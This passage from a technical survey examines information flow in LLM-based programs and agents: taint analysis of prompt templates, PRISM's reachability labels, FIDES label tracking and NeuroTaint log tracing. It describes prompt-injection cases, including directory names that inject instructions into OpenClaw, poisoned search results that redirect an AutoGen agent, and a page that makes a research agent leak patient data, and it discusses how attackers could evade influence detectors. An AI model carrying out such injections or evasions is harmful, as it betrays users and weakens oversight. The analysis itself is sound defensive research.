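where *T* is the prompt template, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the values that the program puts in its placeholders, *M* is the model and *o* is its output. The shop assistant's template has four placeholders, for the locale, the note, the page and the message. To follow any of them past the call, an analyser needs a flow summary for *M*, but the model's code contains no rule from which anyone could write one. A single summary would not fit every call anyway, because the model may copy a page word for word under one template and reduce it to "yes" or "no" under another.

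Without a summary, a careful slicer has to treat every placeholder as affecting the model's response, while most taint tools treat none of them that way. The paper tested the cautious approach on 353 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and a dangerous operation in the same program, such as running a command. Three reviewers decided by majority that in 110 pairs, text from an attacker who controlled the placeholder could pass through the model's response and reach the operation. The cautious approach finds all 110 but adds 243 false alarms, so only 31% of its reports are correct, and the paper calls this unusable. Treating no placeholder as affecting the response would raise no false alarms but miss all 110 pairs.

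Assuming that every placeholder affects the model's output probably accounts for only some of the 243 false alarms, because the cautious method in this test also reported every pair without checking whether the output could reach the operation. A taint tool that made the same assumption but then traced the output through the code should raise fewer false alarms. In the paper's larger data set, the model fully ignored only a small minority of placeholders, so most of the 243 false alarms are unlikely to come from ignored inputs.

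### Small flows and large effects

Quantitative information flow measures how much information gets through, in bits, rather than just whether any does. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the shop uses a model to sort customers' complaint letters, and the model can answer only "refund", "replace", "reject" or "ask a person". An answer then carries on average at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about a letter, and it can carry that much only if all four answers are equally common. If 97% of letters get "ask a person" and 1% get each of the other answers, the limit falls to 0.24 bits.

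Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, apply this kind of measure to untrusted data. They define contamination as the amount of information someone learns about a program's untrusted inputs by seeing its trusted inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a program combines an untrusted number with a trusted one so that a bit of the untrusted number affects the output only where the trusted number has a 1. A prompt template can similarly limit a document's effect on the output, as the four permitted answers do here.

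Taint analysis rejects any contamination of an output that should be trusted, but Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a limited amount may be acceptable. In their example, a system combines trusted and untrusted sensors, and the untrusted ones may be harmless if they can't distort the result too much. Measuring the amount of contamination works well here because a small distortion in a sensor reading usually does little damage.

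Clarkson and Schneider state that contamination measures only how much untrusted information is in the output, not what anyone does with it. If the output for a complaint letter is "refund", it triggers a payment however few bits it carries. A full translation of the courier's page carries nearly all of the page's information but may do no harm if a customer asked for it.

The average can also understate what an attacker can do. The figure of 0.24 bits assumes ordinary letters, most of which lead to the same answer, but an attacker would try to write one of the rare letters that lead to a refund. Small flows can also add up in an agent loop. A page that controlled ten successive choices among four actions could select any of about a million sequences. Clarkson and Schneider warn that the sum of the bits from separate runs is only an upper bound, because a later run may repeat information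 that an earlier one revealed.

### Inputs that look ignored

An input can affect an output even when the output alone reveals nothing about that input. Another of Clarkson and Schneider's programs takes one untrusted bit and one trusted bit, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Changing only the untrusted bit always changes the output. But if the trusted bit is random, someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the untrusted bit. To detect the influence, an observer has to know the trusted bit or compare two runs that differ only in the untrusted bit.

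Even a comparison of runs can miss an input that matters only for rare values. The function below is an invented example.

```
def choose_action(text):
    if text == TRIGGER:
        return "refund"
    return "reply"
```

Suppose `TRIGGER` is a string of 20 lowercase letters. There are 26²⁰ such strings, so a random one has about a 5 in 10²⁹ chance of producing a refund. A tester trying a billion random strings a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a 2% chance of finding it. The average information flow on random strings is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ bits, too small for any measurement to distinguish from zero, even though anyone who knows the string can get a refund every time.

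A programmer who reads this function sees the comparison at once, and a slicer keeps `text` because of that comparison. A model's behavior is much harder to read from its weights, so testers mostly rely on trials. If 300 randomly chosen courier pages don't change the assistant's choice of tool, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pages from the same pool would change it. These trials give very little evidence about a page that somebody wrote to change that choice.

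Real attacks are usually much easier to find than this trigger, because a model responds to the meaning of a text and an attacker can just write an instruction. Tests with hostile text therefore give much better evidence than tests with random strings, but they cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

A little direct evidence suggests that a model that ignores an ordinary value might not ignore a hostile one. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* labelled placeholders after running each prompt with a plausible value inferred from the code. In 30 of the 353 pairs, the placeholder was labelled "Ignored". Reviewers who did not see the labels, and who assumed that an attacker controlled the value, judged that the attacker's text could still reach the dangerous operation in four of those 30. Some of the four may also have had a visible effect, because a placeholder can have several labels,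 and the reviewers did not carry out attacks. Still, it would be unsafe to remove an input from a security audit just because the model ignored an ordinary value.

### Whether to keep every path

For security, this is a strong argument for keeping every path that an attacker might use. An attacker needs only one value that works and can choose it after seeing how the program behaves, so a tool that drops a path because ordinary inputs had no effect may miss an attack. The labelling method in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* is only partly cautious. It treats a placeholder as able to affect the output when none of the method's labels fits, but drops a placeholder if all the labels assigned to it indicate that the content was ignored or blocked. The paper therefore claims soundness only relative to the labels.

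The objection to methods that follow every potential flow is that people cannot work through the results. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that such methods produce many cases that cannot occur but that someone must still analyse. Hough and Bell, in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, report that tools that track taint in a running program have become far less precise when they also follow control flow. In one case, a tool for finding the inputs behind a failure marked almost all of a program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant.

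A smaller number of dependences can also be too many to check by hand. At five minutes each, one person would need about 20 weeks of full-time work to check the 9,821 that Cui's tool found. A tired reviewer who closes alerts without reading them may miss more real attacks than a tool that drops the least likely paths.

An auditor compiling an inventory of prompt inputs can avoid much of this conflict by keeping every path and using evidence of influence only to decide which to check first. That order should also depend on the possible harm. A path from the courier's page to `send_refund` deserves attention even after thousands of trials with no observed effect, while a path that can only change the tone of a greeting can wait. A tool that blocks a software release whenever it finds a path can't do this, because it must either stop the release or let the path through.

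## Measuring which prompt inputs show up in the output

An auditor ranking a long list of paths needs some evidence of what models usually do with each input. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* collects this evidence with a method called PRISM, running thousands of prompts from public programs and looking for traces of each input in the model's output. It then uses the results to shorten taint reports and slices. The paper appeared in March 2026, and a later revision changed the labels, the data and most of the results.

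### From a prompt to a label

The prompts come from PromptSet, a collection of Python programs on GitHub that call language models. An AI agent read each program, found the model calls, and used the surrounding code to make up a plausible value for every placeholder. It then ran the completed prompt and saved the output. Removing duplicates left 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

For each pair, a labeller compares the placeholder's value with the output and judges how much of the value remains there. PRISM uses five levels for this, a coarser scale than the bits used in quantitative information flow. The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the shop assistant.

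| Level | What is left of the value | If the value is the courier's page |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Its exact words | The reply repeats a sentence from the page |
| L3 | Its meaning, in other words | The reply explains the delay more politely |
| L2 | A shortened version | The reply condenses the page to one line |
| L1 | A decision, score or category | The model outputs only "late" |
| L0 | Nothing visible | The reply is about returning shoes |

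PRISM also classifies the output as prose, structured data or something executable, because a program may run a command, whereas it would only display a sentence. Two of the developers derived 15 labels from these two dimensions. They added ten more after reading 200 pairs and found no others in a second round of reading. One label, "Keyword Echo", means that the output repeats key terms from the value. A pair can have several labels, and in the March version 45.5% did.

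Let *L*(*p*) be the set of labels for placeholder *p*, and let *N* be the set of labels meaning that none of the content came through. PRISM marks *p* as unreachable only if

*L*(*p*) ⊆ *N*

In the March version, *N* contains four labels. "Ignored" means that the value had no observable effect. The other three mean that the model lacked the information to use the value, lacked the ability to use it, or refused on policy grounds. A single label outside *N* is enough to keep the placeholder.

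### How many inputs left no trace

Three models from independent families labelled all 8,119 pairs, and PRISM uses their consensus. The developers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the agreement observed and *C* the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for the three models and 0.72 when human experts joined them, which researchers usually call substantial. The developers also estimated a 0.09% chance that the next file would need a new label. So people and models can apply the labels consistently, and almost every output fits one. But the raters all read the same output, so they could all miss an effect that left no trace in it.

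The "Ignored" label applied to 9.3% of the pairs, or about 755, but only 7.0% had no label outside *N*, so at least a quarter of the "Ignored" pairs also had a label for content that reached the output. These labels seem to contradict each other, and PRISM's rule keeps the placeholder when this happens.

Even if every label were right, removing 7.0% of the entries would only shorten a list of 100 inputs to 93. The share also depends on the labeller and the model that wrote the output. In the March version, which used one labelling model and a slightly larger data set, 13.2% of pairs were labelled "Ignored". *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of PRISM's developers, found that 12–14% of placeholders did not reach the outputs of four small open models. Small models may more often be unable to use the inputs a program gives them.

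### The test on dangerous operations

The taint test uses 353 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and a dangerous operation. Reviewers judged 110 of these pairs to be real routes for an attacker. Those 110 come from only 22 programs, and five of those programs supply 44 of them, so the test covers fewer independent situations than its size suggests.

Precision is the share of reported pairs that are real, and recall is the share of real pairs that the method reports. F1 combines them:

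F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

The cautious approach of reporting every pair has an F1 of 47.5% (220/463). A language model that read the code without PRISM's labels reached at most 62.8%, and PRISM reached up to 81.7%.

| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every pair | 110 | 0 | 243 | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
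| PRISM, best revised result | 103 | 7 | 39 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| March version, labels alone | 108 | 2 | 204 | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| March version, labels and code check | 96 | 14 | 2 | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The percentages in the results table for the best revised result, which used GPT-5.5, imply that PRISM missed seven pairs, but the text of the revised paper gives 17 missed pairs and 17 false alarms. With the text's counts, PRISM would have found 93 pairs, and its precision, recall and F1 would all be 84.5%, which is higher than any F1 the paper reports for it. The difference matters to an auditor because seven misses are about one real route in 16, while 17 are more than one in seven. The table is probably more reliable, since its percentages at least correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

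Labels alone remove few false alarms in this test because they show only whether a value came through to the model's output, and the program may never pass that output to the dangerous operation. In the March version, the labels removed 41 pairs, two of them wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the source code for the remaining pairs and judged whether the model's output could be used to hijack the operation. That step removed 202 of the 204 remaining false alarms, along with 12 real routes.

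The March version gives no result for the code check without the labels, but its counts limit how much the labels could have changed the score. Without the labels, Opus would also have had to judge the 41 removed pairs. F1 would have been 93.3% if it had got them all right, a little better than with the labels, and 77.7% if it had got them all wrong. So the labels changed the score by between −1 and +15 percentage points.

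In the March version, Opus scored 77.9% when it judged each pair directly from the code, the prompt and the output. The best baseline of this kind in the revision scored 62.8%. Both versions have the same 110 real routes and 243 others, so the scores evidently depend a lot on the model and its instructions.

The labels may be more useful for deciding what to check first. In the March data, 20 of the 21 pairs labelled "Code Snippet" were real routes, compared with only one of the 43 labelled as general summaries.

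### Shorter slices

The developers also used the labels to shorten backward slices from the model call. They computed slices with CodeQL for 295 files and put a barrier on any variable that filled only unreachable placeholders in its file. This removed code from the slice if it contributed only to such a variable.

| Files included in the average | Number | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 295 | 1.1% |
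| Files with a barrier | 32 | 10.1% |
| Files that lost at least one line | 14 | 23.1% |

All three rows describe the same saving. The percentage reductions for the individual files add up to about 320%, and the three averages divide that total by 295, 32 and 14 files. The 23.1% leaves out the 281 files in which nothing changed, so it should always appear with the other two. Someone who runs the tool on a new file doesn't know whether it will be one of the 14, so they can expect a reduction of about 1.1%. The average for files that contain ignored placeholders is 10.1%, not the 23% given in the paper's introduction, because 18 of the 32 files with a barrier lost no lines.

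The reduction is small partly because programs often join used and ignored values in one line, and that line has to stay. Many ignored values also come from a constant or an import, so cutting them removes only a line or two.

The shortened slice is also less suitable for a prompt audit. An auditor who wants to know who can write to the prompt needs the lines that fill ignored placeholders, because those lines still change the prompt.

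The developers checked the removed lines by hand and found no lost dependency. In the March version, they did this by confirming that each removed line served only placeholders that human raters had also judged unreachable. This checks the labels but doesn't test whether a different value would have changed the output.

The largest cut in the March version removed 48 of the 127 lines in the slice of an agent called BabyCommandAGI, including code that works out the current directory. Such code can matter for security. In OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant, attackers could use the name of the current directory to attack the agent.

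### Six repaired vulnerabilities in OpenClaw

OpenClaw put the path of its working directory into the system prompt without cleaning it, according to GitHub's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026). If an attacker could get it to run in a directory whose name contained line breaks or invisible characters, those characters could break up the prompt and add instructions. The fixed version removes them, but the code still passes the rest of the name, including any ordinary words, into the prompt.

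This is one of six OpenClaw vulnerabilities on which the developers tested PRISM. They used the code from before and after each repair, which gave six vulnerable and six repaired cases. PRISM classified all 12 correctly, for an F1 of 100%. That is encouraging, but a method that missed 39% of such vulnerabilities would still find all six about once in 20 tries.

The developers also chose cases that favour the method. They went through OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection reports, tried each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept the six that still worked. They attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training. An attack can therefore stop working although the vulnerable code is the same, which would change a label based on the model's output. The test leaves out cases in which a dangerous path exists but the known attack fails. PRISM would be most likely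 to drop a path wrongly in those cases, because a differently worded attack might still succeed.

In the March version, labels alone were enough to classify all 12 pairs. The attacker's text had the label "Content Expansion" in all six vulnerable programs. After the repairs, five of these labels changed to "Ignored" and one to a policy refusal. The developers conclude that the repairs changed how the model handles the attacker's text.

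That explanation fits the directory name but not CVE-2026-22175, another of the six. GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026) describes it as a flaw in how OpenClaw approves commands. A user can tell OpenClaw to always allow a command. If the command ran inside certain wrapper programs, OpenClaw stored the approval for the wrapper, not for the program inside it, and then allowed any later command in the same wrapper. The fix ties the approval to the inner program. NIST's *CVE-2026-22175* also describes an approval bypass and classifies the weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

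This approval check runs after the model has requested a command. Neither description mentions a change to the prompt, so the model could request the same command before and after the repair. PRISM's new label for the repaired program is correct, but if the descriptions are complete, something other than the repair must have caused the change, such as a different response on a second run.

### Ordinary values and hostile values

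Each label describes what a model did with one plausible value, but an attacker chooses the value. Xu and colleagues tested the labels' stability by having other models make up new values for 100 placeholders. The verdict on whether the value reaches the output stayed the same for 96–98% of them. Agreement could be much lower among the few inputs first judged unreachable, which an auditor might drop. If there were 13 of these, four changed verdicts could include almost a third of them.

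A test that changes the input only once can also miss its influence. For the 906 pairs on which Qwen3-8B was most confident of its output, Xu and colleagues replaced the value with four others in turn and also removed it. In 84 cases where the input reached the output, the first replacement made no difference but another value did.

They also proved that a model can pay almost no attention to one value and still depend completely on another in the same place. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier parts of its text, and each earlier part gets a weight between 0 and 1. In their example, a placeholder has the value *u*, and its weight is

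*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−20*u*))

The weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when *u* is −1, so the placeholder has almost no effect on the output. When *u* is 1, the weight is almost 1 and the output changes. The researchers found nothing this extreme in their data, which contained only ordinary values.

PRISM's rule for refusals would also hide a stranger's ability to stop the assistant from working. Suppose a stranger adds something to the courier's page that makes the shop assistant refuse to answer. The customer gets no delivery date because of the page, yet PRISM would mark the page as unreachable. The rule makes sense for checking whether an attacker's words can end up in a command, since a refusal contains no command. Refusals were rare in the March data, at 22 of 9,083 pairs, so counting them differently would hardly change the totals.

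An input can also shape an answer without leaving visible content in it. The March labels dropped two real routes. The developers attribute this to indirect effects and give the example of a system prompt that subtly shapes the style of generated code.

Other research suggests that such effects extend beyond style. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that ordinary text in a prompt can steer a model's decision even when it contains no evidence for a different answer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text can greatly change a model's performance on individual examples while its overall accuracy stays stable, so a test that compared only averages would miss the effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that steer a model despite being unrelated to the task. The search needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker who can query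 the model might be able to run it too.

Models may also be poor judges of such effects. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model judges that removing them would not. Labelling another model's output is a different task, but this is still a reason to be careful when three models agree that an input had no effect.

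PRISM can also attribute part of an output to an input that had no effect on it. If the customer's message and the courier's page both mention a strike, a reply mentioning the strike will seem to reflect both, even though it might have been identical without the page.

### Predicting the labels from attention

Labelling every call this way is slow and fairly expensive. Xu and colleagues measured about 13 seconds and $0.041 per pair for each labelling model, so labelling PRISM's 8,119 pairs once with three models would cost about $1,000. Their tool, Sightline, takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. It runs an open model over the recorded prompt and output, measures the attention from the output to each placeholder, and applies a small classifier trained on labelled examples. If the original model is closed, a different, open model can process the recorded call instead.

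Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss about 1% of the inputs that reach the output. On programs outside its training data, it removed 44–66% of the inputs labeled unreachable. Since only 12–14% of inputs were unreachable, this shortens the full list of inputs by about 5–9%.

One of their tests did not depend on labels. They planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts and kept the 476 outputs that repeated one exactly. Sightline reported the input in every case. But exact copying is probably the easiest kind of influence to detect, and the 1% miss rate still relies on labels that treat a refusal as a case where the input did not reach the output. That rate is also an average that holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can deliberately write text that does not resemble them.

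## Tracing influence in recorded and running agents

PRISM and Sightline each examine one model call, but an agent makes many. The courier's page may enter the prompt in the second call, influence a note the model writes in the fifth, and affect a refund a week later. To follow the page that far, a tool has to track data while the agent runs or reconstruct the page's route from a log. Tracking during the run makes it possible to block the refund. An investigator working from a log can only explain the refund afterwards, but has time to run slower tests.

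### Labels that travel with the data

Run-time label tracking attaches a label to each piece of data when it enters the program. Whenever the program combines several pieces, it computes the result's label from theirs. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, anything combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted. Security researchers call this operation a join and write it ⊔. If the context of a model call contains the texts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the label of the output *o* is

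ℓ(*o*) = ℓ(*c*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*c*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*c*ₙ)

The output therefore inherits the most restrictive label of anything in its context. A careful slicer also treats every input as affecting the output, but it covers every text the code allows, while the label covers only what was in the prompt in that run. The label is good evidence that text with that label was in the prompt, but not that the text influenced the output.

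*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that applies this rule. The planner is the part of an agent that decides what to send to the model and what to do with its replies. Before a consequential tool call, such as a payment, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One policy requires that the choice of tool and all its arguments come from a trusted context. If the courier's page is in the conversation when the model requests a refund, the request inherits the page's label and FIDES blocks it, even if the page is harmless. Ordinary code makes that decision, so an attacker can't change it with clever wording.

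Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written to a piece of data, and a join merges these lists. The label on a reply from the shop assistant might then list the customer, the courier and the shop's staff, which is close to what an auditor of prompt inputs wants to know.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which restricts the direct flow of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant contacts the courier only when a private order record shows a delay, the contact reveals the delay. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

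The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, and the protection depends on correct labels. FIDES treats user messages, system messages and tool descriptions as trusted, so a hostile tool description from another company would be labeled as trusted, and nothing later in the run would correct the label.

### Why so much becomes untrusted

Under the join rule, one untrusted page makes the whole conversation untrusted for as long as the page stays in it. Researchers call this label creep. Costa and colleagues measured how it affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The basic planner tracks labels but puts every tool result straight into the conversation.

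| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES does better than the basic planner in three environments because it keeps untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents. This way, the shop assistant could forward the courier's notice to a customer without the main model reading it.

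If the main model needs information from the notice, a second model without tools can read the notice and answer a question about it. The program can restrict that answer to "yes" or "no", which limits the notice's influence to one bit, and a policy may then accept the answer. The policy must still account for what that bit controls. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their benchmark test.

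With checks, FIDES completes 50% of tasks and the basic planner 42%, averaged over the four environments. FIDES completes fewer travel tasks than the basic planner because the policy allows many travel tools even in untrusted contexts, and because GPT-4o sometimes has trouble using variables.

When Costa and colleagues added attacks, 152 succeeded against the basic planner without checks, and none succeeded against any planner with checks. Their labeling made this result likely, because they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every place a benchmark attack could come from, but a developer labeling a real shop's data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

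The cautious rule is still in use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem and says that for now a system can only assume the union of the input labels. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the labels of all inputs that may have influenced an output.

### Dropping the labels of inputs that made no difference

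An early attempt to relax the rule came from a group with several of the same Microsoft researchers. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that the answer needed. With two labels, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on the full context and keep its answer.
2. Remove the untrusted documents and measure how likely the model finds the same answer given only the trusted ones.
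3. If the answer is almost as likely as before, accept the trusted label.
4. Run the model again on the trusted documents alone, and return this new answer with the trusted label.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability that the model gives each token of the answer (a geometric average). The method accepts the smaller context if

perplexity without the untrusted documents − perplexity with them ≤ λ

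where the developer chooses λ. Suppose the model gives each token of "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" a probability of 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 with only the trusted ones. The perplexities are 1.25 and 1.43. The difference of 0.18 is within the limit of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, so the label becomes trusted. At a probability of 0.6, the difference would be 0.42 and the label would stay untrusted.

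Step 4 makes the method safe because the model writes the returned answer without the untrusted documents. If the estimate of influence is wrong, even because an attacker manipulated it, the error can make the answer worse but can't put the attacker's words into it. The attacker still has some control over the label, because hostile text can change the first answer so much that the second can't match it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use distracting text to keep the label from improving.

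They tested the method with Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on three sets of data:

- In 64 questions about invented personal records, each of 14 documents had its own label, which gives 16,384 possible combinations. Both models found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions.
- In 3,465 questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, a better label was possible for 647. The smaller model found it in 57% of those cases and the larger one in 39%.
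- In 40 agent conversations, a better label was possible for 20. The smaller model found it in 17 and the larger one in 19.

The paper's headline figure of more than 85% comes from those last 20 conversations, which the researchers wrote. The result is encouraging, but 20 conversations are too few to show how often the method would help a real agent. On the same conversations, asking the model which documents had influenced it had a success rate of 45% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one.

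The method assumes that the original labels are correct. It is certain to find all the best labels only if adding a document never makes an answer less likely, which Siddiqui and colleagues concede isn't always true. It also needs a modest number of extra model calls with two labels, but that number can grow exponentially when every document has its own label.

For an audit, the method's main limitation is that it tests whether the model could have produced the answer without the untrusted text. Suppose the courier's page and the shop's own database both give Tuesday as the delivery date. The second run gives the same answer from the database alone, so the method correctly labels the answer trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a trusted source can endorse untrusted information by repeating it. But the model may still have taken the date from the page in the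 first run, so an auditor explaining that run can't conclude that the page had no influence.

*GIF* (2026) measures influence instead of making a yes-or-no decision. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a span of text inside the model and records how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. This shows how sensitive the output is to small changes around the original text, but a completely different page could have a much larger effect.

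### From a log back to a source

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which was released in April 2026 and works on logs of finished runs. It is designed to show which outside text contributed to a sensitive tool call. The user lists which tools count as sources, such as web search, and which count as sinks, such as sending email.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph from the log. Each node is a tool call with its arguments and session, and each edge records that data from one call may have contributed to another. For every sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find the sources that could have reached it. It then compares each source's text with the arguments of the sink call, using four tests ordered by how much computation they require.

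| Test | What counts as a match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | A unique code that NeuroTaint added to the source text | Rewriting that drops the code |
| Wording | Overlap of at least 15% of the shorter text | A complete paraphrase |
| Meaning | Similarity of at least 0.60 between the whole texts | One relevant sentence in a long page |
| Meaning by passage | The same comparison for each part of the source | Influence that leaves no content behind |

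NeuroTaint compares meanings by using a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the angle between the two lists. The marker test requires NeuroTaint to be running already when the source text arrives, so it doesn't work on older logs.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT Researcher, an agent that reads web pages and writes reports, reads a hostile page that leads it to include details from a confidential patient note, reworded in the style of an analyst. The report repeats no complete phrase from the source, but its meaning is close enough for NeuroTaint to connect the two.

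If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint checks whether the source text influenced the agent's choice of action. It replaces that text with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. In the paper's example, an agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen normally passes search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned result makes the agent send its work to an outside web address instead. The judge concludes that the agent wouldn't have done this without the poisoned result.

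Cai and colleagues say that such attacks leave no trace of the source in the tool call. In their example, though, the outside address appears in both the search result and the call, so the wording test should find it. The judge would be more useful if a page had made the agent choose one ordinary tool over another without supplying the arguments.

In the third example, which spans two sessions, an agent using Mem0, a memory library, stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint saves the forecast's label with the stored text and saves the whole graph at the end of the session. When the agent retrieves the forecast, NeuroTaint restores both, so the report remains connected to the original document. In the shop assistant, this would solve much of the problem with `read_note`, because the note would come back with a record that the courier's page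 had contributed to it.

Newer systems that enforce policies while the agent runs also keep labels on stored data. *SPA* (2026) restores the label of a saved result when a later request uses it. It also adds the label of any condition that decided whether a step would run, so it follows control dependence as well as data dependence. *Flowsh* keeps one label for each file, so one untrusted line makes the whole file untrusted.

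### What the 400 scenarios measure

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text is supposed to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%, for an F1 of 0.928. A baseline they call FIDES had an F1 of 0.522.

Cai and colleagues built the benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of no existing one with suitable labels. Two of them reviewed the scenarios and fixed the labels before comparing the tools. But the labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, and nobody reran the agents to measure influence. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. They attribute such drops to stronger models blocking some attacks before they reach a sink. The labels still count those attacks, so a tool's recall can fall because it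 didn't report influence that never occurred.

NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the sink's content merely shared a topic with the untrusted source. It raised only two other false alarms. Such scenarios are a small part of TaintBench, but they would be common in a real shop, where almost every text is about parcels and refunds. If they had made up half of the 200 negative scenarios, precision would have been about 65% at the same error rates. PRISM's labels have a similar weakness when two inputs mention the same thing.

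NeuroTaint's usual threshold for similar meaning is 0.60, but the paper uses 0.95 for what it calls "safe-control policies". If those are the policies for TaintBench's harmless scenarios, the higher threshold gave NeuroTaint information about the correct answer, and its precision on unlabeled logs would be lower.

The FIDES baseline is much simpler than the planner that Costa and colleagues built. FIDES is meant to prevent harmful calls, so Cai and colleagues had to adapt it to explain finished runs. Their version treats a known path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. It does worse than flagging all 400 scenarios, which would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667.

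This is partly because the baseline raised no alerts in four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which contain 40 of its 92 misses. The adapted rule probably didn't cover how these frameworks connect their tools. Without these four frameworks, the baseline's F1 rises to 0.578, while NeuroTaint's stays at 0.927.

The adaptation also misses cases that the published planner would catch. Cai and colleagues report that FIDES can't detect the AutoGen attack, because the search result changes which tool the agent calls. But under the join rule, every model output after the search result is untrusted, including the request for the other tool. FIDES would either block that request or have already hidden the search result in a variable the main model couldn't read. The published algorithm also labels data that tools write to storage, so a program could save those labels for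 later sessions.

The comparison is good evidence that matching meanings and testing for influence work better than a rule based only on paths between tools, but it is weak evidence about FIDES. On InjecAgent, an established benchmark that labels unsafe actions, the two tools scored almost the same in the basic setting, 0.994 and 0.993.

### When removing a text changes nothing

NeuroTaint's last test is a removal test, and so is step 2 of the permissive method. Such tests compare a result with and without an input. They fail when two inputs can each produce the result alone. Suppose the courier's page and an email contain the same hidden instruction to issue a refund:

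| Texts in the prompt | Does the agent request a refund? |
|---|---|
| Page and email | Yes |
| Page only | Yes |
| Email only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Removing only the page or only the email changes nothing. A test that removes one text at a time would therefore find that neither had any influence, although together they caused the refund. NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time, so it should miss this case if its judge predicts correctly. Cai and colleagues provide for the opposite case, in which the agent acts only if both texts are present, so removing either one stops the action.

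Repeated information is common in ordinary documents too. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about long documents that stated the same fact more than once. They then masked either the passage that the benchmark lists as the source or every passage they had found containing the fact. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was masked but not when all the passages they had found were masked. The test used only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large for all four.

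The obvious remedy is to mask all the copies at once, which requires finding them first. An automatic search by Yuan and colleagues closed 78% of the gap between masking one passage and masking every known copy. Even with a perfect search, masking would show only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model had used. An auditor needs to know which copy it was when one came from the shop and the other from a stranger.

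A model may also have learned the same fact in training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by replacing a value, usually a date, throughout the passages given to a model. A model that reports the new value must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the old value is relying on its training. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from training, and most models cited a passage for those answers just as often as for their other answers.

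Replacing a value gives a clearer result than removing it because the two possible sources then give different answers. An auditor could change the delivery date on the courier's page from Tuesday to Friday and see which day the assistant gives. But the replacement has to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of another model's records, the output gave both values and disputed the source.

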